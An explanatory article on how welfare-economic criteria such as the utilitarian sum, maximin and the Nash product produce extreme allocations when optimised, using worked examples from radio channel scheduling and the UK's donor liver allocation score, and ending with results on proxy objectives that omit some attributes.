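# Degenerate corner solutions when welfare-economic criteria become AI objectives

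## The four criteria and why maximising them can produce extremes

Welfare economics judges outcomes by how well off they leave the people they affect. Its standard tests for cases where people's interests conflict include Pareto optimality, the utilitarian sum, maximin and the Nash product. Economists mostly used these tests to compare a few policies or bargains that someone had already proposed. Engineers and AI researchers now also use them as objectives for software to maximise. *Social Welfare Functions*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, suggests that such measures "could support decision making by beneficial AI systems", and Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose them as a general way of building fairness into AI. But an optimiser, which searches for the highest-scoring option, can arrive at an outcome that no sensible person would have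 proposed, such as giving everything to one individual.

### Utility and the feasible set

A utility is a number that represents how well an outcome serves one person. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived such numbers from preferences. If a person can consistently rank any two prospects, including gambles such as a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac, then some set of numbers reproduces that ranking, and the number for a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the numbers for its prizes. Many sets of numbers represent the same preferences, since all of one person's utilities can be multiplied by a positive constant without changing the ranking. Comparing utilities between people therefore requires a further assumption, which the example below makes.

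An outcome can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each person's utility. The feasible set contains every point the optimiser could bring about. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, trace the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1947 and treat every allocation problem, from hospital beds to landing slots, as the choice of one point from this set. The frontier is the outer edge of the feasible set, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

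Two people, A and B, share one unit of a divisible good. A receives a share x and B receives the rest. A's utility is 2x and B's is 1 − x, so A gets twice as much utility as B from each bit of the good. The frontier is a straight line from (0, 1), where B has everything, to (2, 0), where A does. If the optimiser may throw some of the good away, the feasible set is the triangle between that line and the point (0, 0).

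### What each criterion selects

An outcome is **Pareto optimal** if no feasible alternative makes one person better off and nobody worse off. Only outcomes that waste some of the good fail this test, so a system instructed only to reach Pareto optimality could stop at any division of the whole unit, including x = 0 and x = 1. A **Pareto improvement**, by contrast, is a change from a stated starting point that benefits someone and harms nobody. Going from an equal split to "A takes all" ends at a Pareto optimal outcome, but it is not a Pareto improvement because B loses half a unit.

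The **utilitarian sum** adds up the utilities:

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

In the example, total utility is 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is highest at x = 1, where A gets everything. B loses one unit of utility for every two that A gains, however much has already moved from B to A. For a fixed population, maximising the sum is the same as maximising average utility, which *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives as a reason for the criterion's appeal. The notes also list an "elitist" measure, which scores an outcome by its best-off member, and describe it as having little to do with fairness. In this example, both measures choose the same division.

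**Maximin** picks the outcome whose worst-off person is best off:

maximise min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

B is worse off when x is large and A when x is small, so the optimum lies where 2x = 1 − x, at x = 1/3, with a utility of 2/3 for each. The criterion comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Chen and Hooker (2020) point out in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* that Rawls meant it for the design of social institutions and the distribution of "primary goods", the things that any rational person would want, and not for utility in general. The difference matters in the example because A gets the smaller share precisely because A makes better use of the good. If A's utility were 200x, maximin would leave A with 1/201 of the good. Maximin also ignores everyone except the worst-off person. A refinement called leximax fixes this by raising the worst-off person first, then the second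 worst-off, and so on.

The **Nash product** multiplies people's gains over a disagreement point d, the utilities they would have if they reached no agreement:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

The maximisation covers only outcomes in which nobody is worse off than at the disagreement point. Nash derived the rule for two people from a short list of axioms. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the product is 2x(1 − x), which peaks at x = 1/2, where A's utility is 1 and B's is 1/2. Replacing the factor of 2 with any other positive constant would not change the answer, because the rule depends on proportional changes in utility. Moving from x = 1/3 to x = 1/2 raises A's utility by 50 per cent and lowers B's by 25 per cent, so the product rises. At x = 1/2, any further move raises one person's utility by the same percentage as it lowers the other's.

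The Nash solution depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose B would keep a utility of 0.9 without any agreement and A would have nothing. The product becomes 2x(0.1 − x), and A's share drops to 0.05. Chen and Hooker object generally to treating the Nash solution as fair, since even perfectly rational bargaining can produce an unfair result from an unfair starting point.

### One family with a dial

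The sum, the Nash product and maximin are all members of one family of formulas, which the economist Anthony Atkinson studied in 1970 as a way of expressing aversion to inequality:

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−a) / (1 − a), for a ≥ 0 and a ≠ 1

At a = 0 this is the plain sum of utilities. At a = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so W = Σ log uᵢ replaces it. Maximising this sum of logarithms also maximises the product of the utilities, which is the Nash product with its disagreement point at zero. As a grows towards infinity, the smallest utility dominates the total and the optimum approaches maximin.

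In the division example the best x for any a above zero satisfies

x / (1 − x) = 2^((1−a)/a)

which gives x = 2/3 at a = 1/2, x = 1/2 at a = 1, about 0.41 at a = 2, and a limit of 1/3. Every one of these points lies on the frontier; *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes raising the parameter as tracing the frontier from the sum's solution towards the maximin one. But a small a does very little. At a = 0.1 A still receives 512/513 of the good.

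If one person has twice the utility of another, the formula allows the better-off person to lose up to 2^a units for each unit the worse-off person gains. That is two units at a = 1 and four at a = 2. Chen and Hooker complain that the parameter a has no apparent meaning outside the formula, which gives a designer little basis for choosing it. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated worst-case bounds on the share of the largest possible total utility lost at each setting. For 100 people who could each reach the same maximum utility if the others got nothing, the bounds are 81 per cent for the Nash product and 96 per cent for maximin. In the example above, where the two people's maximum utilities differ, the Nash product loses a quarter of the total and maximin a third.

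### Why a linear objective ends at an extreme point

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Feasible sets are often convex, and allowing lotteries makes the others convex in expected utility, because a weighted coin toss between two possible outcomes can produce any point on the line between them. An extreme point of a convex set is one that does not lie between two other points in the set. The extreme points of the triangle in the example are its three corners.

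The equal split, (1, 1/2), is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 1), so its total of 1.5 is the average of their totals, 2 and 1. Every point in the triangle is likewise a weighted average of the corners, and a linear objective gives it the same weighted average of the corners' scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so at least one corner scores at least as high as every other point. This is true for any linear objective on any convex set that is bounded and includes its edge.

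Weighting the two people's utilities does not make an equal split optimal. If A's utility counts for slightly more than half as much as B's, A gets everything. If it counts for slightly less than half, B gets everything. At exactly half, every division gives the same weighted sum, so no choice of weights ranks an equal split above both extremes. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard model of training AI on human preferences also has this form, with an optimum that is generically a vertex.

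A lending experiment by Chen and Hooker has the same structure. They used German credit records, with 200 people at a time as loan applicants and a fixed budget of 5,000 to lend. An applicant's utility was the loan multiplied by the predicted probability of repayment, which is linear in the loan. Maximising the sum therefore gives the applicants most likely to repay everything they asked for until the money runs out, and everyone else gets nothing, except perhaps for one partial loan. Older applicants, whom the records more often label as good risks, received a larger fraction of what they asked for. Proportional fairness, the a = 1 case, spread the loans more evenly between young and old but approved a smaller fraction of the requests overall.

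Diminishing returns can change the answer. Let A's utility be 2√x and B's √(1 − x), so that each extra bit of the good adds less utility than the one before. The sum is now largest at x = 0.8, where the marginal utilities, 1/√x for A and 1/(2√(1 − x)) for B, are equal. A no longer gets everything, because the first small share given to B adds far more utility than A loses by giving it up.

| Criterion | A's share with utilities 2x and 1 − x | A's share with utilities 2√x and √(1 − x) |
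|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nash product, disagreement point (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maximin | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The theorem still holds in the second case, but it no longer implies that one person gets everything, because the frontier is now a curve on which every point is an extreme point. "Corner solution" here means an extreme point at which some person or quantity gets everything, nothing or the minimum allowed, so x = 0.8 is an interior division.

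Diminishing returns do not guarantee an interior division, however. If A's utility is 3 ln(1 + x) and B's is ln(2 − x), returns diminish for both, but maximising the sum still gives A everything, because even at x = 1 A's marginal utility is 1.5 and B's is only 1. The source of the curvature also matters. The square roots above describe how much good the resource does people, which is a question of fact. Raising a from 0 to 1/2 adds similar curvature to the criterion itself, which is a judgement about how much extra weight the worse-off deserve.

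### Corners that are right and interior points that are wrong

A degenerate solution scores best on a criterion but defeats the purpose for which someone chose it. Many corner solutions are not degenerate. If the good is a dose of insulin and only A has diabetes, A should have all of it. In Nash's worked example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects, and the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This solution is also a corner, because it is a vertex of the feasible set and every object goes whole to one owner, yet the bargain looks reasonable. If Bill kept the ball, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but Jack's gain would fall to 4 and the product from 60 to 56.

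An interior optimum, on the other hand, can be worthless. Suppose the good is a medicine that works only as a full dose, but the software still records utilities of 2x for A and 1 − x for B. Maximising the Nash product then splits the dose in half and cures nobody. With the correct utilities, the product is highest when a fair coin toss decides who gets the whole dose, which gives A an expected utility of 1 and B one of 1/2. Nash allowed for bargains in which chance decides who gains. The toss is an even compromise in expectation, but its outcome is still a corner, with one person receiving the whole dose and the other nothing.

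Criteria other than the sum can also produce degenerate corners. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, applied the one-parameter family to a language model that must guess a user's yes-or-no preferences about, for example, a travel itinerary. The model may ask about some of them first, but each question lowers the user's utility by as much as one correct guess raises it. With the plain sum, if the minority is small enough, the best policy is to ask nothing and guess the majority's preferences. A moderate aversion to inequality can make more questions worthwhile and leads the model to hedge its guesses between the groups. Yet as the aversion grows without limit, the best number of questions falls back to zero. However many questions the model asks, some possible user disagrees with every remaining guess and ends up with a utility of zero, so asking cannot raise the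 minimum. A designer who picked maximin to protect people with unusual tastes would get a system that never asks what those tastes are. This result depends on how much each question lowers utility. With data on 5,000 people's sushi preferences, and a loss per question of 0.3 times the gain from a correct guess, the best number of questions rose with inequality aversion, from four to all ten.

### From ranking proposals to searching the whole set

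Suppose a committee proposes three divisions, with x = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Maximising the sum gives 0.6, the Nash product gives 0.5 and maximin gives 0.4. People could argue about which is best, but none is outrageous, because the committee has already discarded the outrageous options. If an optimiser instead searches every x from 0 to 1, maximising the same sum gives x = 1, because no human judgement has narrowed the options first.

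More people make the jump larger. If a million people each turn the good into utility at their own constant rate, maximising the sum gives the entire stock to whoever has the highest rate. More variables add a separate problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables under a system's control, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". B's share is such a variable if the objective counts only A's utility, and using it up raises A's total. Russell was right to say only "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts the claim as likely where maximisation drives the counted variables to values that would not otherwise occur, but finds it less obvious where they need only reach plausible values.

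Search also magnifies measurement errors. Software has only estimates of people's true rates, and whoever has the highest of a million estimates probably owes part of that rank to a large upward error. Even a good measure may not identify the true maximum. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* uses the example of arm strength and grip strength, which correlate strongly although the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip. This hardly matters when there are only three proposals to compare. How much it matters in a wide search depends on whether the errors or the designer's true goal has the heavier tail, meaning that its extreme values are more common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on Goodhart's law (the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target), reports that harder optimisation seems to remain useful when the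 true goal has the heavier tail. If the errors do, the whole stock is likely to go to somebody whose rate the software has badly overestimated.

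## Sharing a radio channel under three objectives

Wireless engineers have tried using the utilitarian sum, maximin and the Nash product to divide a radio channel among devices with good and bad signals. They call these objectives total capacity, max-min fairness and proportional fairness, respectively. Max-min fairness refines maximin by also raising the rates of better-off devices wherever this doesn't lower the rate of a worse-off one. A device close to the base station can send many more bits per second than one at the edge of the station's range, so giving the distant device any airtime lowers the total.

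### Two laptops on one channel

Suppose a laptop near the base station can send 11 megabits per second (Mb/s) and a distant one can send 1 Mb/s. Only one can transmit at a time. If the near laptop has a share p of the airtime, their average rates are 11p and 1 − p Mb/s. This is the earlier division problem with 11 in place of 2.

The total is 1 + 10p, so maximising it gives the near laptop all the airtime. Maximin sets 11p equal to 1 − p, which puts p at 1/12. The Nash product, 11p(1 − p), peaks at p = 1/2.

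| Objective | Near laptop's airtime | Near laptop's rate (Mb/s) | Far laptop's rate (Mb/s) | Total (Mb/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | all | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Maximin | 1/12 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Nash product | 1/2 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

Liew and Zhang (2006), in *Proportional Fairness in Multi-channel Multi-rate Wireless Networks*, solved this example for any two link speeds. If the far laptop's speed drops to 0.01 Mb/s, maximin gives it 99.9 per cent of the airtime, and both laptops get just under 0.01 Mb/s. The Nash product still splits the airtime in half, so the near laptop keeps its 5.5 Mb/s. With any number of devices on one channel, the Nash product gives each the same airtime, so a device with a bad signal cannot slow down the others.

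Early Wi-Fi behaved like the maximin row. In *Performance anomaly of 802.11b*, Heusse, Rousseau and colleagues (2003) connected laptops to an access point and forced one of them to a lower speed. With two laptops at 11 Mb/s, each got a little over 3 Mb/s of useful throughput. When one dropped to 1 Mb/s, both got 0.76 Mb/s, somewhat below the ideal 0.92 because of protocol overhead. This happened because 802.11b gave every device the same long-run chance to send a packet, which seems fair. But a packet of a given size takes eleven times as long to send at 1 Mb/s as at 11 Mb/s, so the slower laptop used far more of the airtime.

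### Why the sum starves most of a network

Radunović and Le Boudec (2004), in *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks*, asked whether such results were specific to certain radios. They modelled networks in which devices send data to each other directly or through relays. A flow is the traffic from one source to one destination. A link's rate rises with its signal-to-noise ratio, where the noise includes interference from every other device transmitting at the same time. An ideal scheduler, with complete information about channel conditions, sets when each device transmits and at what power. Because it can alternate between schedules, the feasible set of long-run average rates is convex.

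Their theorem about the sum of rates assumes steady channel conditions, no battery limits and a rate that keeps growing with the signal-to-noise ratio. If two links transmit at full power together, they interfere with each other, so extra power soon stops improving either signal. A link transmitting alone has no such ceiling, so at very high power the best schedule has one strong transmitter at a time. The total rate is then linear in the shares of airtime, and all the airtime goes to whichever flow delivers the most bits per second of airtime. Relayed flows are at a disadvantage because they need airtime for every hop. In the limit, one flow (or several, if they tie) takes the channel and every other flow's rate becomes negligible by comparison.

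A limit theorem doesn't specify how much power is needed to produce this outcome. Radunović and Le Boudec simulated random networks of twelve devices, six sending to the other six, in a square 100 metres across. At low power, maximizing the total rate was acceptably fair because the flows hardly interfered with each other. When maximum power exceeded the background noise by more than 70 decibels (a factor of ten million), which is within the range of real equipment, typically only one of the six flows had a positive rate. Finding the optimum was too laborious for them to simulate larger networks.

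Random fading, the fluctuation of signals over time, makes the result less extreme because a distant device occasionally has the best channel. In simulations with two flows and random fading, maximizing the sum was less unfair, but above 70 decibels one flow still got nothing. Weighting did not help much either. One popular objective multiplies each flow's rate by the distance it covers, to compensate long links. But if rates fall with the cube of distance, a link twice as long has an eighth of the rate and a quarter of the weighted score, so the short link still gets everything.

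### Why maximin slows everyone down

For max-min fairness, the proof uses what Radunović and Le Boudec call the solidarity property: from any feasible allocation, a small cut in one flow's rate allows a small gain in any other flow's rate without reducing the rest. Radio networks have this property if all devices can receive each other's signals and battery life does not restrict them, because the scheduler can silence one link for a moment and use the time for another. If a max-min fair allocation gave flow A a higher rate than flow B, the scheduler could shift a little time from A to B, leaving B better off and still slower than A. That contradicts max-min fairness, so all the rates must be equal, and a single nearly disconnected device reduces every flow's rate to almost nothing. The theorem also holds under random fading.

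Wired networks often lack the property. Suppose two flows leave the same computer over one cable, and the second continues along a narrower one. Once the narrow cable is full, slowing the first flow doesn't speed up the second, so the first keeps its higher rate under max-min fairness. This difference explains why max-min fairness worked well enough on wired networks but did so badly on wireless ones. It also explains the Wi-Fi measurements, because Radunović and Le Boudec proved that 802.11 devices communicating directly with one base station implement max-min fairness, and any other protocol that achieved it would have the same trouble.

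Battery limits weaken both results. If devices must keep their average power low, max-min rates need not be equal, although the simulations still showed large losses when the limits were loose. With very tight limits, all three objectives produced nearly the same allocation.

### Proportional fairness and the Nash product

Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, studied simple rules by which computers on a large network raise their sending rates gradually and cut them when they meet congestion. They showed that such rules can settle at an allocation with a property called proportional fairness. An allocation x is proportionally fair if, for every feasible alternative y, the percentage changes add up to zero or less:

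Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ) / xᵢ ≤ 0

In the laptop example, moving from the maximin rates of 0.92 each to 5.5 and 0.5 raises one laptop's rate by 500 per cent and lowers the other's by 45 per cent, so the maximin division fails the test. Moving from 5.5 and 0.5 to any other division of the airtime produces percentage changes that cancel exactly.

The same allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates, because a small change in log x is the proportional change in x. It therefore also maximises the product of the rates. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks* (Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg, 2000) showed that proportional fairness is a Nash bargaining solution. *On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel* (Shum and Sung, 2006) states that this requires the disagreement point to be zero for everyone.

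Yaïche and colleagues also allowed the disagreement point to be a set of minimum rates that the network guarantees. Suppose the network guarantees the far laptop 0.4 Mb/s. The Nash product becomes 11p(0.6 − p), which peaks at p = 0.3. The near laptop's rate falls from 5.5 to 3.3 Mb/s and the far laptop's rises from 0.5 to 0.7 Mb/s, even though the far laptop already had more than its guarantee. If the engineer had instead imposed 0.4 Mb/s as a welfare floor and left the disagreement point at zero, the rates would not have changed.

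Proportional fairness maximises the product of the devices' rates, which is zero if any rate is zero, so it never shuts out a device that could have had a positive rate. But if some device has no usable link, every allocation scores zero (minus infinity, in logarithms), and the criterion provides no basis for choosing among them. Liew and Zhang's remedy is to remove such devices before optimising.

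Proportional fairness does not spread every resource evenly either. Liew and Zhang give an example with two channels, on which the first user can send at rates of 1 and 2 and the second at rates of 1 and 3. The optimum gives the first user all of the first channel and a quarter of the second, for a total rate of 1.5. The second user gets the rest, for a total rate of 2.25. With two users and any number of channels, there is always an optimum in which they share at most one channel. Giving a whole channel to one user is a corner in the allocation of channels, but it does no harm because the criterion depends on each user's total rate.

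Radunović and Le Boudec found in simulations that proportional fairness kept every flow going and delivered up to ten times the total rate of max-min fairness at high power. Nearby objectives in the one-parameter family did worse. The allocation at a = 1/2 was almost as unfair as the one that maximized the total rate, and the allocation at a = 2 was almost as inefficient as the max-min one. They recommended redesigning 802.11 around proportional fairness. Their choice of measures favoured a compromise, since they measured fairness by closeness to the max-min allocation and efficiency by closeness to the largest total. Each extreme objective therefore scored perfectly on one measure and poorly on the other. Maximizing the total rate is still hard to defend on any measure of fairness, because it leaves five flows out of six with nothing.

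How much maximin reduces the total rate depends on the feasible set, which better radios can change. Shum and Sung analysed many devices transmitting at once to a receiver that decodes all their signals jointly, a technique that Radunović and Le Boudec had left out as too complex for the networks of the time. In this setting, max-min and proportional fairness give the same rates, which also achieve the largest possible total. For a base station sending to K devices, by contrast, proportional fairness always achieves at least 1/K of the largest total, but in bad cases hardly more. The two laptops are close to such a case, with a total of 6 Mb/s out of a possible 11.

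### The scheduler in mobile networks

A base station can choose which user to serve one slot at a time, without solving the optimisation problem in advance. Qualcomm's High Data Rate system, an early mobile data network, divided time into slots of 1.67 milliseconds and served one user in each. For every user, it divided the rate possible in the next slot by that user's average rate so far, then served the user with the highest ratio. Kushner and Whiting (2002) credit this algorithm to the engineer David Tse. In *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, they proved that under broad conditions the averages converge to the allocation with the largest sum of logarithms. They add a tiny constant to each average to avoid dividing by zero. The algorithm works because serving a user raises the logarithm of that user's average roughly in proportion to the user's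 ratio, so each slot goes where it adds most to the sum.

If the near laptop has had 60 per cent of the airtime, the averages are 6.6 and 0.4, and the ratios are 11/6.6 = 1.67 and 1/0.4 = 2.5. The far laptop has the higher ratio, so it goes next. The ratios are equal only when both laptops have had the same airtime.

The rule does better than plain turn-taking when signals fluctuate. Suppose each laptop's speed is independently either 1.5 times or 0.5 times its usual value, with equal probability. Fixed turns would still average 5.5 and 0.5 Mb/s. The proportional fair scheduler picks whichever laptop is faster relative to its own usual speed, which raises the averages to 6.875 and 0.625 Mb/s, a gain of 25 per cent for both. A scheduler that always picked the higher current rate would never serve the far laptop, because its best speed is 1.5 Mb/s and the other's worst is 5.5.

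Users have to wait for this gain. Caire, Müller and Knopp (2007), in *Hard Fairness Versus Proportional Fairness in Wireless Communications*, note that averaging over a longer period raises throughput but makes delays more irregular. They also found that when a channel carries many bits per unit of bandwidth, the best scheme that guarantees each user a fixed rate gives up little throughput compared with the proportional fair scheduler and can even beat it.

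Third-generation mobile standards adopted the rule for data that can tolerate delay, and according to *TailO-RAN* (2025), most commercial schedulers are optimised versions of it. Some add priorities. *Scaling 5G-TSN Bridges* (2026), a study of factory networks, describes a version that weights each connection by its service requirements, because the plain rule cannot distinguish urgent control messages from video on the same device. Always serving the best channel can still produce the corner solution. *ALLSTaR* (2025), a project that uses language models to write schedulers, tested several rules that ignore service requirements, and this was the only one that starved at least one device in every run. *An Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Radio Resource Management* (2025) reports the same tendency in the objective for a learned controller, and adds the rate of the worst-served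 5 per cent of users to counter it.

### Why radio is an easy case

Few allocation problems suit these criteria as well as sharing a radio channel. A base station can measure everyone's rate in the same unit, although Yaïche and colleagues point out that users' utilities are known only qualitatively. Airtime can also be divided finely, and half a channel is still useful, while half a dose of medicine may not be.

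Throughput is still only a proxy for welfare. Half a megabit per second may be enough for email but useless for a video call. Liew and Zhang see no solid foundation for assuming that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of throughput, and they defend proportional fairness because it gives the same airtime to people who pay the same fee. Engineers who use the Nash solution also don't need to work out how much more a megabit is worth to one user than to another, as they would for the sum or maximin, because rescaling one person's utility doesn't change the solution.

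Zero is a natural disagreement point when a base station controls access, because a device that the station never schedules sends nothing. Choosing it is much less contentious than deciding what each person would have if all of humanity failed to agree. But even in radio, the disagreement point depends on what controls access. For devices that can all transmit at once, Shum and Sung instead propose the rate each would get if its receiver treated the others' signals as noise. A device with a more powerful transmitter then starts from a stronger position.

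Under a central scheduler, users also have no way to threaten each other, because a user who refuses to take part loses their own connection and frees airtime for everyone else. But the scheduler has to rely on the devices' reports of their channel conditions. Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026) found in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation* that inflated reports can cause persistent starvation even under proportional fairness.

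## Allocating donor livers by total life gained

Donor livers are much harder to share out than airtime, because nobody can measure the benefit in advance and a single patient usually gets the whole organ, though surgeons can sometimes split one between a child and an adult. The United Kingdom nevertheless allocates many of its livers by a rule close to the utilitarian sum. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, which the public body NHS Blood and Transplant introduced in March 2018, software predicts how much life each waiting patient would gain from a particular liver, and the patient with the largest predicted gain gets the first offer. Giving one person the whole liver is a corner solution, but an unobjectionable one, because half a liver would usually help nobody. Critics object instead to the ranking, which tends to put older patients above younger ones who probably have more years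 to gain.

### The Transplant Benefit Score

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three goals that a national scheme could pursue. Need puts the sickest patients first, utility puts first those who would live longest after a transplant, and benefit puts first those whose predicted survival would increase most with a transplant. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers chose benefit. They built statistical models of survival on the waiting list and after a transplant, then simulated how each goal would have allocated livers among patients whose records they had not used to build the models. Benefit performed best on waiting-list deaths and total years of life.

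The Transplant Benefit Score is a subtraction:

score = expected days alive in the five years after the transplant − expected days alive in the next five years without one

The largest possible score is therefore 1,826 days. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and six about the donor, so the ranking can change with every liver.

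The software searches a narrow set of options. It ranks only patients of suitable weight and blood group, and only if the liver has not gone to someone in several higher-priority groups, which include people whose livers have suddenly failed. The scheme excludes livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, and local doctors choose who gets those. Doctors can also decline an offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025) reports about 6,600 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025, of which about 2,400 followed an offer to a patient ranked by the score.

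### Why the five-year limit favours the most urgent

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations objected to the five-year limit, arguing that it underestimates the benefit to younger people. They cited a 2024 study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, who calculated scores from the records of patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. The study used 1,808 complete records of patients ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, with representative synthetic data for the other inputs. It therefore measures how the formula ranks people, not which of them received livers.

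| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 | −598 |
| Days alive after a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 | +26 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 | +611 |

About 96 per cent of the gap comes from the first row, though the figure is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly. Predicted survival after a transplant hardly varies between the two groups, so the score is roughly a constant minus the time a patient would survive on the waiting list. The scheme's designers meant it to balance need against utility, but it ranks these patients almost entirely by need.

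The values in the second row vary little because most recipients outlive the five-year limit. If three quarters of patients lived the full five years and the rest died halfway through on average, the figure would be about 1,599 days. The score would be the same whether those survivors lived another five years or another forty.

Suppose, for illustration, that the median younger patient would live 30 years after a transplant and the median older patient ten. Without one, they would live 2.4 and 0.7 years. The younger patient's lifetime gain is then 27.6 years and the older patient's 9.3. Under the five-year limit, the gains become 2.6 and 4.3, and the older patient goes first. Doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't change that order. The younger patient would go first only if the limit exceeded 11.7 years.

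Attia and colleagues also compared the score with three standard measures of liver disease severity, which had the same medians in both age groups. An older patient could score high enough to expect an offer while below 49 on the British severity scale, the usual minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients had to be above 60 on that scale to expect an offer. The American programme and Eurotransplant, which several European countries share, did not prioritise by age.

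### Did the scheme save lives?

Allen and colleagues found that the scheme met its aims in its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell, survival from the day of joining the list improved, and survival after transplant did not worsen. Attia and colleagues accept that short-term deaths on the list fell, and add that death rates became equal across the age range as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. If older patients had previously been dying at a higher rate, part of that shift corrected a disadvantage.

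The evidence compares outcomes before and after the scheme began. But the scheme replaced zones with a national list at the same time as it replaced doctors' judgement of need with the score, so both changes may have contributed to the improvement. The longer record is also less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the periods since, which include the pandemic, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

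None of these measures can settle the complaint about age. A death at 30 and a death at 65 each count as one death, and one-year survival doesn't measure how long patients live after the first year.

### Liver cancer and the data behind the score

In March 2023 Attia and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet*, "Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme". Stutchfield, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) continued the exchange that July with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a reply to a response. The patient organisations cite both letters as evidence of an unintended effect on people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main liver cancer the scheme covers. The scheme's monitoring committee had already raised concerns about how few offers these patients received.

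NHS Blood and Transplant's November 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, describes the weaknesses in the data. The original models used data from patients registered between 2006 and 2012. The model of waiting-list survival for cancer patients used only 660 complete records. Few patients of any kind are still waiting after two years, so there was little data to support predictions for years three to five, although the score needs all five years. The predictions also varied greatly depending on which registration year was used as the baseline.

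The model has to predict how soon patients would die without a transplant, but nobody can observe this for patients who received one. Between 2006 and 2016 livers generally went to the patients in greatest need, so treating transplant recipients like any other patients who left the list would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who remained on the list, which made the estimates much less certain.

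To update the models, they added patients registered up to 2016 and replaced the observed baseline survival curve with a simulated one informed by other registries. They compared 14 simulations by deaths, total years of life and how often a cancer patient ranked first. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the model for patients without cancer, although the analysis had found it statistically significant. In April 2025 the patient organisations were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

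By then a formal review was under way. PSC Support's *NLOS* reported in September 2025 that the review's draft recommended a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond the severity scale. Age would no longer enter the score unadjusted. Patients with certain diagnoses would get extra points, and individuals could appeal. Adjusting for age and counting quality of life would probably alter the ranking more than changing from benefit to need, because the current score already tracks need so closely.

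Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe is one of the researchers who had criticised the score in *The Lancet*. NHS Blood and Transplant's November 2025 *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* lists work on the effects of the recommendations as in progress.

### What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

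The score omits quality of life and survival beyond five years. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved, under certain assumptions, how a powerful optimiser treats attributes that its objective omits. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and once the limited resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The optimiser receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

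Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the optimiser could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted one and raise its score. Russell had warned that this would often happen to unconstrained variables. The theorem gives conditions under which it always happens, including to the welfare of anyone the objective omits.

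That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem concerns cases where it isn't. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually push the person's true utility down to that level or below it if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, for every level u, the set of states satisfying

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Here C(s) ≤ 0 expresses the resource limit and U is the person's true utility. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the guarantee to hold for every such proxy. Diminishing returns can supply it, since the gains from a counted attribute then shrink while the losses from an omitted one don't.

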